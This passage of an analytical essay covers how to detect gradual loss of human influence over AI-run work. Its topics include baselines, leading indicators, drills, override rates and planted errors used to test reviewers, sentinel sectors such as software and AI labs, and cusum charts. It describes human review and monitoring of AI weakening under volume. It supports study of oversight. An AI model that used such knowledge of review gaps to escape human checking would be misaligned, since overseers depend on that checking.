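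A *counterfactual* is an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which analysts can use to separate AI's effect from other causes. In the example, ordinary software would have taken over some decisions anyway, so only part of the decline can be attributed to AI. Analysts can compare agencies that adopted AI with agencies that didn't, but once every agency has adopted it, they have to rely on a model. Someone who wants to delay a response can always propose a model in which the decline would have happened regardless. The cause may also matter less than it seems, because people have lost their say over the benefits system whether AI or older software was responsible.

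The last option is a *normative minimum*, a level people decide they should not go below whatever the history. A legislature might require that anyone who loses a benefit can reach an official with the power to restore it, or that an agency keep enough trained staff to run for a month without AI. This option comes closest to what people care about, and it still works when they have forgotten what earlier conditions were like. But someone has to justify the number, and a minimum of 60% triggers no warning while the share falls from 80% to 60%. Agencies may even treat the minimum as a target. If reversal becomes hard at 65%, a warning at 60% comes too late, so the minimum needs a safety margin above the suspected threshold.

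### The missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, November 2026) estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. About 31.9 million people hold such jobs, compared with the roughly 33.4 million that path would have produced (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The size of the shortfall depends on the 33.4 million figure, which is extrapolated rather than measured.

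A small change in the path would eliminate the shortfall. If the path assumed growth after 2019 of about two thirds of a percentage point a year below the old trend, it would end at today's 31.9 million jobs. An ageing workforce might account for some of that slower growth, and the researchers caution that interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may also have contributed.

Earlier in 2026, *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, had arrived at a figure twice as large. It extended the trend of 2015–2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year. By early 2026 these sectors were about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below that path. Levanon's sectors appear to be broader than those in the November report, so the baseline doesn't explain the whole difference. But on his figures,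 assuming growth of 1.4% a year instead of 1.9% would cut the shortfall to about 1.9 million.

Levanon defends his trend because growth was steady for five years and across industries. He adds that employment had nearly returned to the trend by late 2022 before falling away. He argues that a temporary disturbance would produce a narrowing gap, whereas this one is widening. That is a fair argument against a temporary shock, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause, because any lasting slowdown in growth widens the gap from an extended trend line every year. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), similar sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, so three years of flat employment would put them 1.7 million below that pace.

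A fixed baseline gives a smaller but more reliable result. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, so white-collar jobs are clearly doing worse than others even without a trend line. The decline is harder to attribute to AI, because Axios dates the peak to November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and employers can hardly have replaced many people with it by then. AI may well have deepened a decline that began for other reasons.

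The report's figures on junior jobs raise the same issue. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, and it barely changed in the broader economy. That average includes years in which AI might have reduced the share, which would make the drop look smaller than it was. The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 is also in the average and could have the opposite effect. Including a pre-2020 average as well would help readers judge the size of the drop.

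### Keeping a baseline honest

Agencies should record the baseline before they start using AI. Pedersen and colleagues found that endoscopists in Norway did about as well after losing AI as before they had it, which they could not have found without the earlier data. The record should include the raw data and the definition of a "human-made decision", since one definition might count an official's four-second approval of an AI recommendation and another might not. Where AI is already in place, an agency can still record today's value, provided it labels that value as late. Memory is a poor substitute for a record. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, one of the study's researchers warned that time can distort both individual and collective memories.

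Publishing more than one baseline makes it harder to mislead people by choosing a convenient one. British poverty statistics count people below 60% of the current median income and, separately, people below 60% of the median in a fixed earlier year, adjusted for inflation. When the median fell in 2010–11, the first count fell too, although poor households had not become better off in real terms. For AI delegation, a fixed baseline and a minimum should probably determine when a response is due. A rolling average could catch sudden jumps, and a counterfactual could help identify the cause.

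Baselines sometimes need revising because agencies merge and definitions change. The World Meteorological Organization updates its 30-year climate "normals" every decade but keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for long-term change. An agency that rebases its figures should likewise continue the old series alongside the new, explain the change, and state whether the new baseline would have changed any past alarm. The people who would have to respond to an alarm shouldn't be able to approve the revision alone, since moving the baseline is often the easiest way to turn the alarm off.

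## Choosing signals that move before influence is lost

A careful baseline is of little use if an agency measures something that changes only after its staff can no longer take the work back. Many obvious statistics probably change too late in this way. Wages can hold up while people are paid to approve AI systems' decisions, and employment may fall only once employers are confident they can manage without the staff. Warning signs in elections could appear even later. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared, so voters might keep replacing governments whose ministries can no longer carry out a policy without AI.

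### How to test a leading indicator

Anyone proposing a leading indicator should be able to explain why it moves early. For instance, building permits fall before construction jobs do because builders need a permit before they hire a crew. Without such an explanation, nobody can tell when the indicator is about to stop giving early warning.

The next step is to check the indicator against past turning points, counting its misses and false alarms and measuring how far ahead it moved. An indicator can pass by luck. One that is right 70% of the time will predict eight events in a row correctly about once in 17 tries, and someone who searches through hundreds of data series will find several with the same record. The indicator therefore has to work on events that were not used to choose it.

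Analysts also need to test an indicator on the figures available at the time. Statistical offices keep revising their data, so a test that uses only revised figures relies on information that nobody had at the time. In November 2026, Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) noted that revisions had lowered US industrial production, relative to January 2025, by about 1.4 percentage points. The latest estimate of quarterly GDP growth had risen by 0.9 points.

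### What injury counts missed at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and a fire at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that plant goals and incentive schemes used only personal safety metrics such as this rate.

Injury rates mostly reflect falls and other simple accidents. Explosions have different causes, such as faulty instruments and overdue repairs, so a plant can get better at preventing falls while its safeguards against explosions deteriorate. By the end of 2004, Texas City had resolved only 33% of the action items from its investigations of process-safety incidents, which are those that could lead to fires, explosions or toxic releases. On the day of the disaster, the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid in a tower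 when the actual level was 158 feet.

The CSB wanted companies to watch such safeguards directly, for example by tracking whether they completed inspections on time. It classed near misses as lagging indicators because they occur only after a safeguard has failed. But near misses still come before the explosion, so whether an indicator is leading depends on which outcome people are trying to prevent.

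The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* describes the board's request for a national standard on these indicators, and the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010. The standard's top two tiers count releases of hazardous material by severity. The third covers challenges to safeguards, such as pressure forcing a relief valve open, and the fourth covers routine work such as inspections and training. Events in the lower tiers are much more common, so a plant can learn from them without waiting for a disaster.

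The case for these indicators rests more on causal reasoning than on a proven record of prediction. Investigators identified the backlog at the Texas City refinery after the explosion there. To judge how well a backlog predicts explosions, they would also need to know how many refineries had a similar backlog and did not explode.

The old measures were hard to replace. The federal workplace regulator focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. EHS Today's *CSB* (2012) reports that companies and regulators were still judging offshore safety largely by injuries and deaths before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. Better indicators can also go wrong if people fill them in carelessly or fear the result. Texas City staff had checked off startup steps they hadn't completed, and the site was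 leaving some incidents unreported "in fear of consequences", according to its 2005 business plan.

### Recession signals from 2022 to 2024

Economists have had many more turning points to learn from, though still few. Their best-known signal is an inverted yield curve, where short-term government debt pays more interest than long-term debt. It often means investors expect interest rates to fall, as they usually do in a recession. Economists at the Canadian bank BMO found that the gap between ten-year and three-month rates turned negative 6 to 17 months before each of the seven pre-pandemic recessions since 1969. It turned negative again in November 2022, which implied a recession by April 2024.

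Campbell Harvey, the Duke University economist who popularised the indicator, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that it was "8 for 8" since 1968 with no false alarms, though BMO counts an earlier one in 1966. Despite this record, Harvey expected the new signal to be false. A year later he had changed his mind because the Federal Reserve had kept raising interest rates, Rosen reported in *The inventor of the market's most famous recession indicator* (2024). The indicator then pointed to a recession in the first half of 2024, but the economy grew in both quarters. Harvey had also suggested that companies now saw the inversion as a warning and behaved more cautiously, which could eventually make it useless for forecasting.

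In *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, Mufan Chen of the University of Wisconsin tested recession indicators the way any indicator should be tested, by fitting models for eight countries on data up to 2021 and judging them on data from 2022 to early 2026. The US model based on the yield curve alone gave a high probability of recession in 2024. Adding the debt burden of households and firms improved the forecasts in five countries, including the United States, and worsened them in three. Chen notes that the best scores were generally well below 0.25, the error score for always forecasting a 50% chance. That standard is easy to beat, because always forecasting a 0% chance would have scored a perfect 0 wherever no recession occurred.

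The Conference Board, an American business research group, combines ten indicators into a Leading Economic Index. In December 2022, it projected a recession starting around the beginning of 2023, which didn't happen (Conference Board, 2022). It dropped the warning in February 2024, when most of the components had improved over six months. Charts in the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Fell Slightly in January* (2026) show that the index's recession signal returned in 2025 and was last active that August, again without a recession. According to the release, consumer expectations have weighed on the index since mid-2021. Four of the ten components also track manufacturing, which employs fewer than one in ten American workers, so the index may partly have reflected consumer pessimism and weak manufacturing in an otherwise growing economy.

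The economist Claudia Sahm designed her rule to tell governments when to start sending out relief. It signals a recession when the three-month average of unemployment is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), this had happened by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960, with a clear false alarm in 1976. The signal usually comes after a recession has started but before the official announcement, which sometimes comes after the recession has ended. That is early enough to send relief payments, but it would be too late for responses that take much longer to prepare, such as training a new generation of tax inspectors.

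In July 2024 the Sahm rule reading reached 0.53, and no recession followed. Sahm had already warned that the rule was probably overstating the weakness because immigration and the pandemic had changed the number of people looking for work (Fortune, 2024). This can only be part of the explanation, because the Congressional Research Service found that almost two thirds of the past year's rise in unemployment came from people who had lost jobs, though layoffs remained low. Sahm later told Krugman (2025), in *An Interview With Claudia Sahm*, that the half-point level is an empirical pattern with "nothing magical" about it.

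Data revisions also mattered. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* uses the unemployment figures available in each month. Econbrowser (2024) recalculated it from current data and got 0.49, just under the trigger level. GDP had caused a similar problem two years earlier. It appeared to shrink in the first two quarters of 2022, which met a popular definition of recession, but statisticians later revised one of those quarters to growth (Fortune, 2024).

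All three signals gave false alarms within about two years of each other, despite long records. Sahm's doubts and Harvey's initial ones suggest that people who understand why an indicator works can sometimes tell when it will fail. But Harvey later abandoned his doubts, which were correct, so expert judgement isn't a reliable safeguard. A candidate signal of gradual disempowerment has no past cases to test it against, so it deserves much less trust than these signals did in 2022.

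### Heavy use is different from lost influence

The amount of work AI does is the easiest thing to count, but it doesn't measure how much control people still have. An office where AI handles 90% of cases may still be firmly under human control if its staff can check the results, change the rules and take the cases back. Staff may have less control in an office where AI handles only 30% of cases, if nobody there understands those cases any more.

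AI use is worth recording because it helps identify where people might be losing influence. But a warning about lost influence needs evidence about what people could do if they wanted a different result. The most promising signals measure whether people could take back a function from AI.

### Drills and restoration time

Drills without AI can give early warning that staff are losing skills, because scores should fall before a real outage exposes the problem. Staff should handle a random batch of real cases, and someone from outside the office should score their speed and accuracy. The closest data in 2026 are still the conflicting Polish and Norwegian results on endoscopists.

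A drill can mislead if managers announce it in advance or choose an easy week. A team may also pass only because of a few veterans, then fail after they retire. Separate scores for people who trained before and after AI arrived would reveal this earlier. A drill also shows little about a whole sector if staff can phone another office that is still using AI.

Restoration time is how long an organisation would need to resume work without AI. It matters relative to how long people can go without the service. Suppose a benefits office could stop paying for 14 days before tenants started losing their homes, and would need 5 days to return to manual work (the figures are invented). The office can credibly threaten to switch its AI off. If restoration time grows by 3 days a year, it reaches 14 days after three years and the office can no longer credibly make that threat, even though no payment has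 been late. Tracking restoration time therefore gives an estimate of the lead time, which few other signals do.

Public data on how well organizations could operate without AI are scarce. Since March 2025, British regulators have required banks to show that they can keep disruption to important services within preset limits. But a bank could meet that requirement by switching to a second AI system, so a test of human influence would have to exclude AI backups. Outages provide unplanned tests. When ransomware disabled the Irish health service's computers in May 2021, hospitals cancelled many appointments and went back to pen and paper. Written contingency plans are less trustworthy evidence, partly because several agencies may be counting on rehiring the same retired caseworkers.

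### How often reviewers overturn AI, and whether they are right

Many organisations have a person approve what an AI system proposes. If reviewers lose the skill, time or confidence to disagree, approval becomes a formality. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes measuring the share of actions in software operations that AI tools initiate and the rate at which people override them. The override rate comes closer to measuring human influence than the share of AI-initiated actions, which measures use.

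A falling override rate is ambiguous, though, as these invented figures show.

| | AI decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions reviewers catch | Correct decisions they overturn | All decisions overturned | Errors that get through, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 1% | 8.9% | 2% |
| The AI improves | 2% | 80% | 1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Reviewers stop checking | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2.6% | 8.3% |

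The override rate falls from 8.9% to 2.6% whether the AI has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking carefully. To tell which has happened, a benefits office would need to know what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch. Airports measure something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The office could plant wrong decisions among the real ones, provided it removed them before they reached a claimant. Approval logs would give the overall override rate cheaply, but they don't record whether the AI or the reviewer was right. To find that out, the office could have an independent panel re-examine a random sample of decisions, or check which decisions are upheld on appeal.

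Planted errors have to stay equally difficult from year to year, or reviewers may seem to be catching fewer only because the tests got harder. These tests can also miss influence that was lost before the review. For example, a commander choosing among three plans drawn up by AI might reject the recommended one half the time but never consider a plan outside those three. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* suggests checking whether AI recommendations change the pace and the set of options so much that military review becomes nominal.

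### Hiring the people who will oversee AI later

A drop in entry-level hiring may give the earliest warning. If an auditor needs ten years of practice to challenge an AI system's accounts, a firm that stops taking trainees in 2026 will run short of auditors who can do so in the mid-2030s. Hiring could fall even before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a human skill because they expect AI to replace it, which makes the replacement more likely.

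The useful figure is the number of trainees in a particular trade compared with the number of experienced people that oversight will require. Professional bodies and training hospitals already count many trainees, but future need is harder to estimate. There is suggestive evidence in the falling entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely, and in research on young workers in exposed jobs, but neither isolates the trades that produce overseers. High interest rates can also reduce hiring. Steady hiring can mislead too, because a trainee who only forwards AI drafts counts the same as one who is learning the trade. Drill scores for junior staff would help distinguish the two.

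### Building a track record

Researchers could start testing these signals on single organisations, without waiting for a society to lose control. Agencies and firms sometimes try to take work back from automated systems after a lawsuit, an outage or a quarrel with a supplier, as Indiana did with its welfare system. If a few hundred of them had already recorded drill scores, restoration times, error-catching rates and trainee numbers, researchers could see which measures had worsened before failed attempts but held steady before successful ones. They could then check whether the same pattern held in organisations they hadn't studied. The participants would need to publish their figures on a fixed schedule and keep the originals even after correcting them.

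## Using the sectors that automate first as an early sign

Hardly any organisation records drill scores or restoration times yet, so a track record for those measures is years away. But researchers can already study the industries that have automated much further than others. A *sentinel sector* is an industry or occupation that automates early and that people watch for signs of what may follow elsewhere.

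### What makes a good sentinel

The idea comes from coal mining. In the 1890s the physiologist John Scott Haldane recommended using small animals to detect carbon monoxide, and British miners carried canaries underground until the 1980s. The gas harms canaries and people in the same way, by replacing oxygen in the blood. Canaries breathe much faster for their size, so they collapse sooner, and miners who saw one sway on its perch usually had time to get out. Canaries gave no early warning of a weak roof, because they don't react to one any sooner than people do.

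Health agencies use sentinels too. Some American health departments keep flocks of chickens and test their blood for West Nile virus, since the same mosquitoes bite chickens and people. For flu, agencies rely on selected doctors' practices to report cases every week. These practices count cases more carefully and report them faster than others do, though their patients don't fall ill any earlier.

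A good sentinel sector must be exposed to AI earlier than other sectors or react to it faster. It must also lose human influence through the same mechanism as the others, do so early enough for them to act, and have good records.

The time to act may be shorter than it looks. Suppose, in an invented example, that software firms adopt AI in year 0, the damage to human control becomes visible in year 3, and courts are expected to adopt AI in year 8. If courts need four years to put protections in place, they finish in year 7, a year before they need them. But courts would start with much better AI than the software firms had, which might tempt them to adopt it in year 6, a year before the protections are ready.

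### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) applied the idea to employment in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the American payroll company ADP to compare workers by age and by how exposed their occupations are to AI. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Since November 2022, young people's employment had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

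The declines came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. It also rose among experienced workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. If this pattern continues, it could add to the future shortage of people with enough experience to oversee AI.

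The main cause may not be AI but rising interest rates or a correction of pandemic over-hiring, as with the missing white-collar jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for exposure to interest rates and excluded technology firms. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Over-hiring is a poor explanation because by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others.

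But the gap shrinks after accounting for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, especially in education, health care and public administration. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring depend heavily on how the researchers set up the analysis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

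Other research offers some support. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites similar results on junior employment from Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found reduced hiring of exposed young workers in both Britain and the United States.

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, so rigid employment law probably doesn't explain this result.

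The Danish and American results can both be right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread displacement, and Humlum and Vestergaard studied workers of all ages and the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. But the Danish study compared people and workplaces that used AI with those that didn't, which tests AI's effect more directly than comparing occupations. Its result is a good reason not to attribute the whole 19% gap to AI.

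### Translators, freelancers and customer support

Translators have worked with capable automation for longer. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared parts of the United States where people used Google Translate heavily with parts where they used it less. For each extra percentage point of use, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimated that the country would otherwise have had about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023.

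Freelance markets may react fastest, because a client can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anybody. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that within months of ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing-related work on Upwork were getting about 2% fewer jobs a month and earning about 5% less. A strong record of past work didn't protect them. This makes freelance markets a quick signal of falling demand for human work, but freelancers rarely had much say over their clients' decisions even before then.

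Customer support offers more encouraging evidence about what people can still do. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and beginners improved most. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, which suggests they had learned from it.

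That assistant left a person in charge of every conversation, but newer systems often don't. Employers have still been able to change their minds. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had linked to an AI voice bot, after a union challenged them. The bank acted within weeks, while the staff were still there. A warning would be more urgent if companies tried to bring back human support and couldn't.

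### Software: more output, less human review

Employment figures are weak evidence of who makes the decisions. Software has much better data on this because developers keep unusually complete records. On platforms such as GitHub, a developer submits a proposed change to a program as a *pull request*, and the platform stores who reviewed it and what the reviewers wrote. Developers also adopted AI early. AI's share of new American code rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*.

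*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more code changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions meant for users. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

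The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simple version of their production equation illustrates this:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, and Y is finished software. An exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. The equal weights are invented. All three quantities start at 1. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, finished software rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26.

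As long as a firm can't release software without human reviewers, it has to listen to them, which protects human influence. But this bottleneck also gives the firm a strong reason to stop depending on them. One possible warning sign would be software releases catching up with code output while the amount of human review stays flat, although the same pattern would appear if AI code improved and needed less checking.

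One company has already moved some way in this direction. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm made between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer.

| | Before | By the end |
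|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI may not have caused the whole increase. When He et al. compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

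The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which implies that the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. The problem was the volume of changes, and towards the end the company began approving some automatically.

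The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which could mean that much of the lost review was unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate doesn't capture slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among developers. If fewer people read the code, the firm might struggle to take the work back from AI, even though the software runs well. The company's target was based on the number of merged pull requests and didn't reflect any of these problems, much as injury rates at Texas City hadn't reflected the danger of an explosion.

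This was a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and had no limits on spending, but studies of public code show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI research code. People other than the author reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. For "fleet operators", which the study tracks separately, the share reviewed this way fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

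*On Autopilot?* (2026), which also examines open-source projects, found that 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI received no outside review or comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents wrote most of the reviews that AI-generated changes received. Anyone using review counts to measure human oversight therefore has to separate human reviews from automated ones.

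People can also lose influence before a review starts, like the commander who sees only AI-drafted plans. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of surveyed developers used AI to decide which code changes deserved their attention, and between 13% and 23% let it post review comments on its own.

These studies contain less evidence about who decides what to build. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI was associated with the largest increase in output among managers, at about 86%, so some people who set priorities may have gained a more direct way to carry them out. To find out whether human influence had shrunk overall, researchers would need to know who proposed new features and how often anyone rejected an AI system's plan.

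### AI laboratories, the earliest sentinel

AI companies can use their best models before anyone else can buy them, so any effect on human control should appear at those companies first. The closest outside look so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic makes the Claude models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times,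 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The gap between individual tasks and final results appears here too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In October 2026, AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, so people presumably still controlled those parts, but researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

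The assessment measured how fast the company was progressing. To learn whether people were losing influence over the research, METR would also have to ask who chooses the experiments, whether staff can explain why a new model works better, and how much research they could do in a week without AI.

Outsiders can't check even the conclusions about speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

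The difference between public and private information matters for an early warning. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

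A British parliamentary committee then asked for the unredacted assessment. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide it but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic has understandable commercial reasons for secrecy, and it has given outsiders more access than before. Only two weeks before the assessment came out, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to rely on the company's report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Even so, a flu surveillance network would be little use if each doctor's practice could decide which cases to disclose. For AI companies to work as sentinels, a public body would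 need regular confidential access to an agreed set of figures, including the date staff start using each new model. Anyone watching only public releases could miss models that are already being used to build their successors.

Measurement is also getting harder. Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it found the evidence inadequate, partly because of a flawed staff survey, and asked for more leading indicators.

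### From software to courts, hospitals and ministries

An unrepresentative sentinel can be badly misleading. India used to estimate its HIV infections largely from sentinel clinics. After a national household survey tested about 100,000 people and the government added more sites, the estimate for 2006 fell from 5.7 million to about 2.5 million. The clinics had been useful for following trends, but their patients were not typical of the population.

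Software development automates earlier than most public services because its output is digital, automated tests can catch many mistakes within minutes, and developers rarely need a licence. The table compares it with other sectors, and its entries are rough judgements. The last column describes what a loss of human influence might look like in each sector.

| Sector | How soon mistakes come to light | What slows automation | Possible early sign |
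|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Minutes to months | Reviewers' time | Changes that nobody reads |
| Customer support | Days, through complaints | Customers who want a person | Staff who can't overrule the AI |
| Courts | Months or years, on appeal | Laws that require a judge | Judges signing AI drafts unedited |
| Hospitals | Hours to years | Licensing and liability | Worse results without AI |
| Ministries | Years, if ever | Procurement, secrecy and politics | Officials who can't rework AI advice |

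Courts probably differ the most from software development. If the law requires a judge to sign each ruling, the number of judges could stay the same while AI writes more and more of what they sign. Employment figures would not show this. The fall in code reviews with comments would be a better guide, and a court could track something similar by measuring how much judges change AI drafts. Errors would also do more harm in court, because a developer can reverse a faulty change in minutes, while a wrongly convicted person may wait years for an appeal.

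Regulation and the other tasks in a job can delay automation for years, as they have in radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Radiology had digital images and a growing choice of approved AI tools, yet American hospitals were still short of radiologists nearly a decade later. It would therefore be unwise to predict employment in medicine from employment in software. A decline in doctors' skill may be an earlier warning, although the trials with endoscopists have produced conflicting results on whether AI causes one.

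Ministries might adopt AI faster than courts or hospitals, since an official usually doesn't need a licence to draft a briefing with it. When the British government gave Microsoft's AI assistant to about 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, it reported that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure doesn't measure whether officials still questioned the advice they passed on. Ministers may not find out for years that a policy was based on bad analysis, and even then they may blame something else.

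Software is thus a better guide to the form a loss may take than to its timing or severity. A cautious forecast is that once AI drafts most of an organisation's work, it will produce more than people can check, while the usual performance figures still look good. Researchers could test this in sectors that are just starting to automate, such as insurance claims, by writing down in advance how far they expect human checking to fall and by when. They would also need a small random survey of other workplaces, for the same reason that India needed its household survey.

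## Detecting a lasting change in slow statistics

A researcher who predicts that people will check fewer insurance claims has to tell a lasting fall from ordinary year-to-year variation. This is hard because many social statistics come out only once a year or once a quarter, so two decades of data may amount to 20 numbers. The numbers also fluctuate for temporary reasons, statisticians revise them for years afterwards, and sometimes the definitions change. A lasting change in the level, trend or variability of a series is a *structural break*, and the moment it happens is a *change point*.

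A lasting change in a statistic is much easier to detect afterwards than while it is happening. Economists today can date the productivity slowdown of the 1970s using decades of later figures, but an official in 1974 had only one or two disappointing numbers. A warning system needs a method that works with as little data as that official had.

### Adding up small shortfalls

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed such a method in 1954, for industrial inspection. Suppose an agency's yearly drill without AI has produced an average score of 80, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 4 points. If the agency reacted only to scores three standard deviations from the average, it would ignore anything above 68. A cumulative-sum chart, or *cusum*, adds up smaller shortfalls instead:

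C = max(0, previous C + (80 − score) − 2)

The 2 is an allowance of half a standard deviation, which keeps trivial shortfalls from adding up. Analysts usually set the allowance to half the size of the shift they want to catch. A good year lowers the total, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit, which here is five standard deviations, or 20 points. In this invented example, the underlying average drops to 75 starting in year 5.

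| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 81 | 78 | 77 | 82 | 75 | 77 | 72 | 79 | 74 | 76 | 75 | 73 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 23 |

The alarm sounds in year 12, the eighth year of lower scores, although no single score came near 68.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the average number of observations before an alarm. Its cusum has the same allowance and limit but tests for rises as well as falls.

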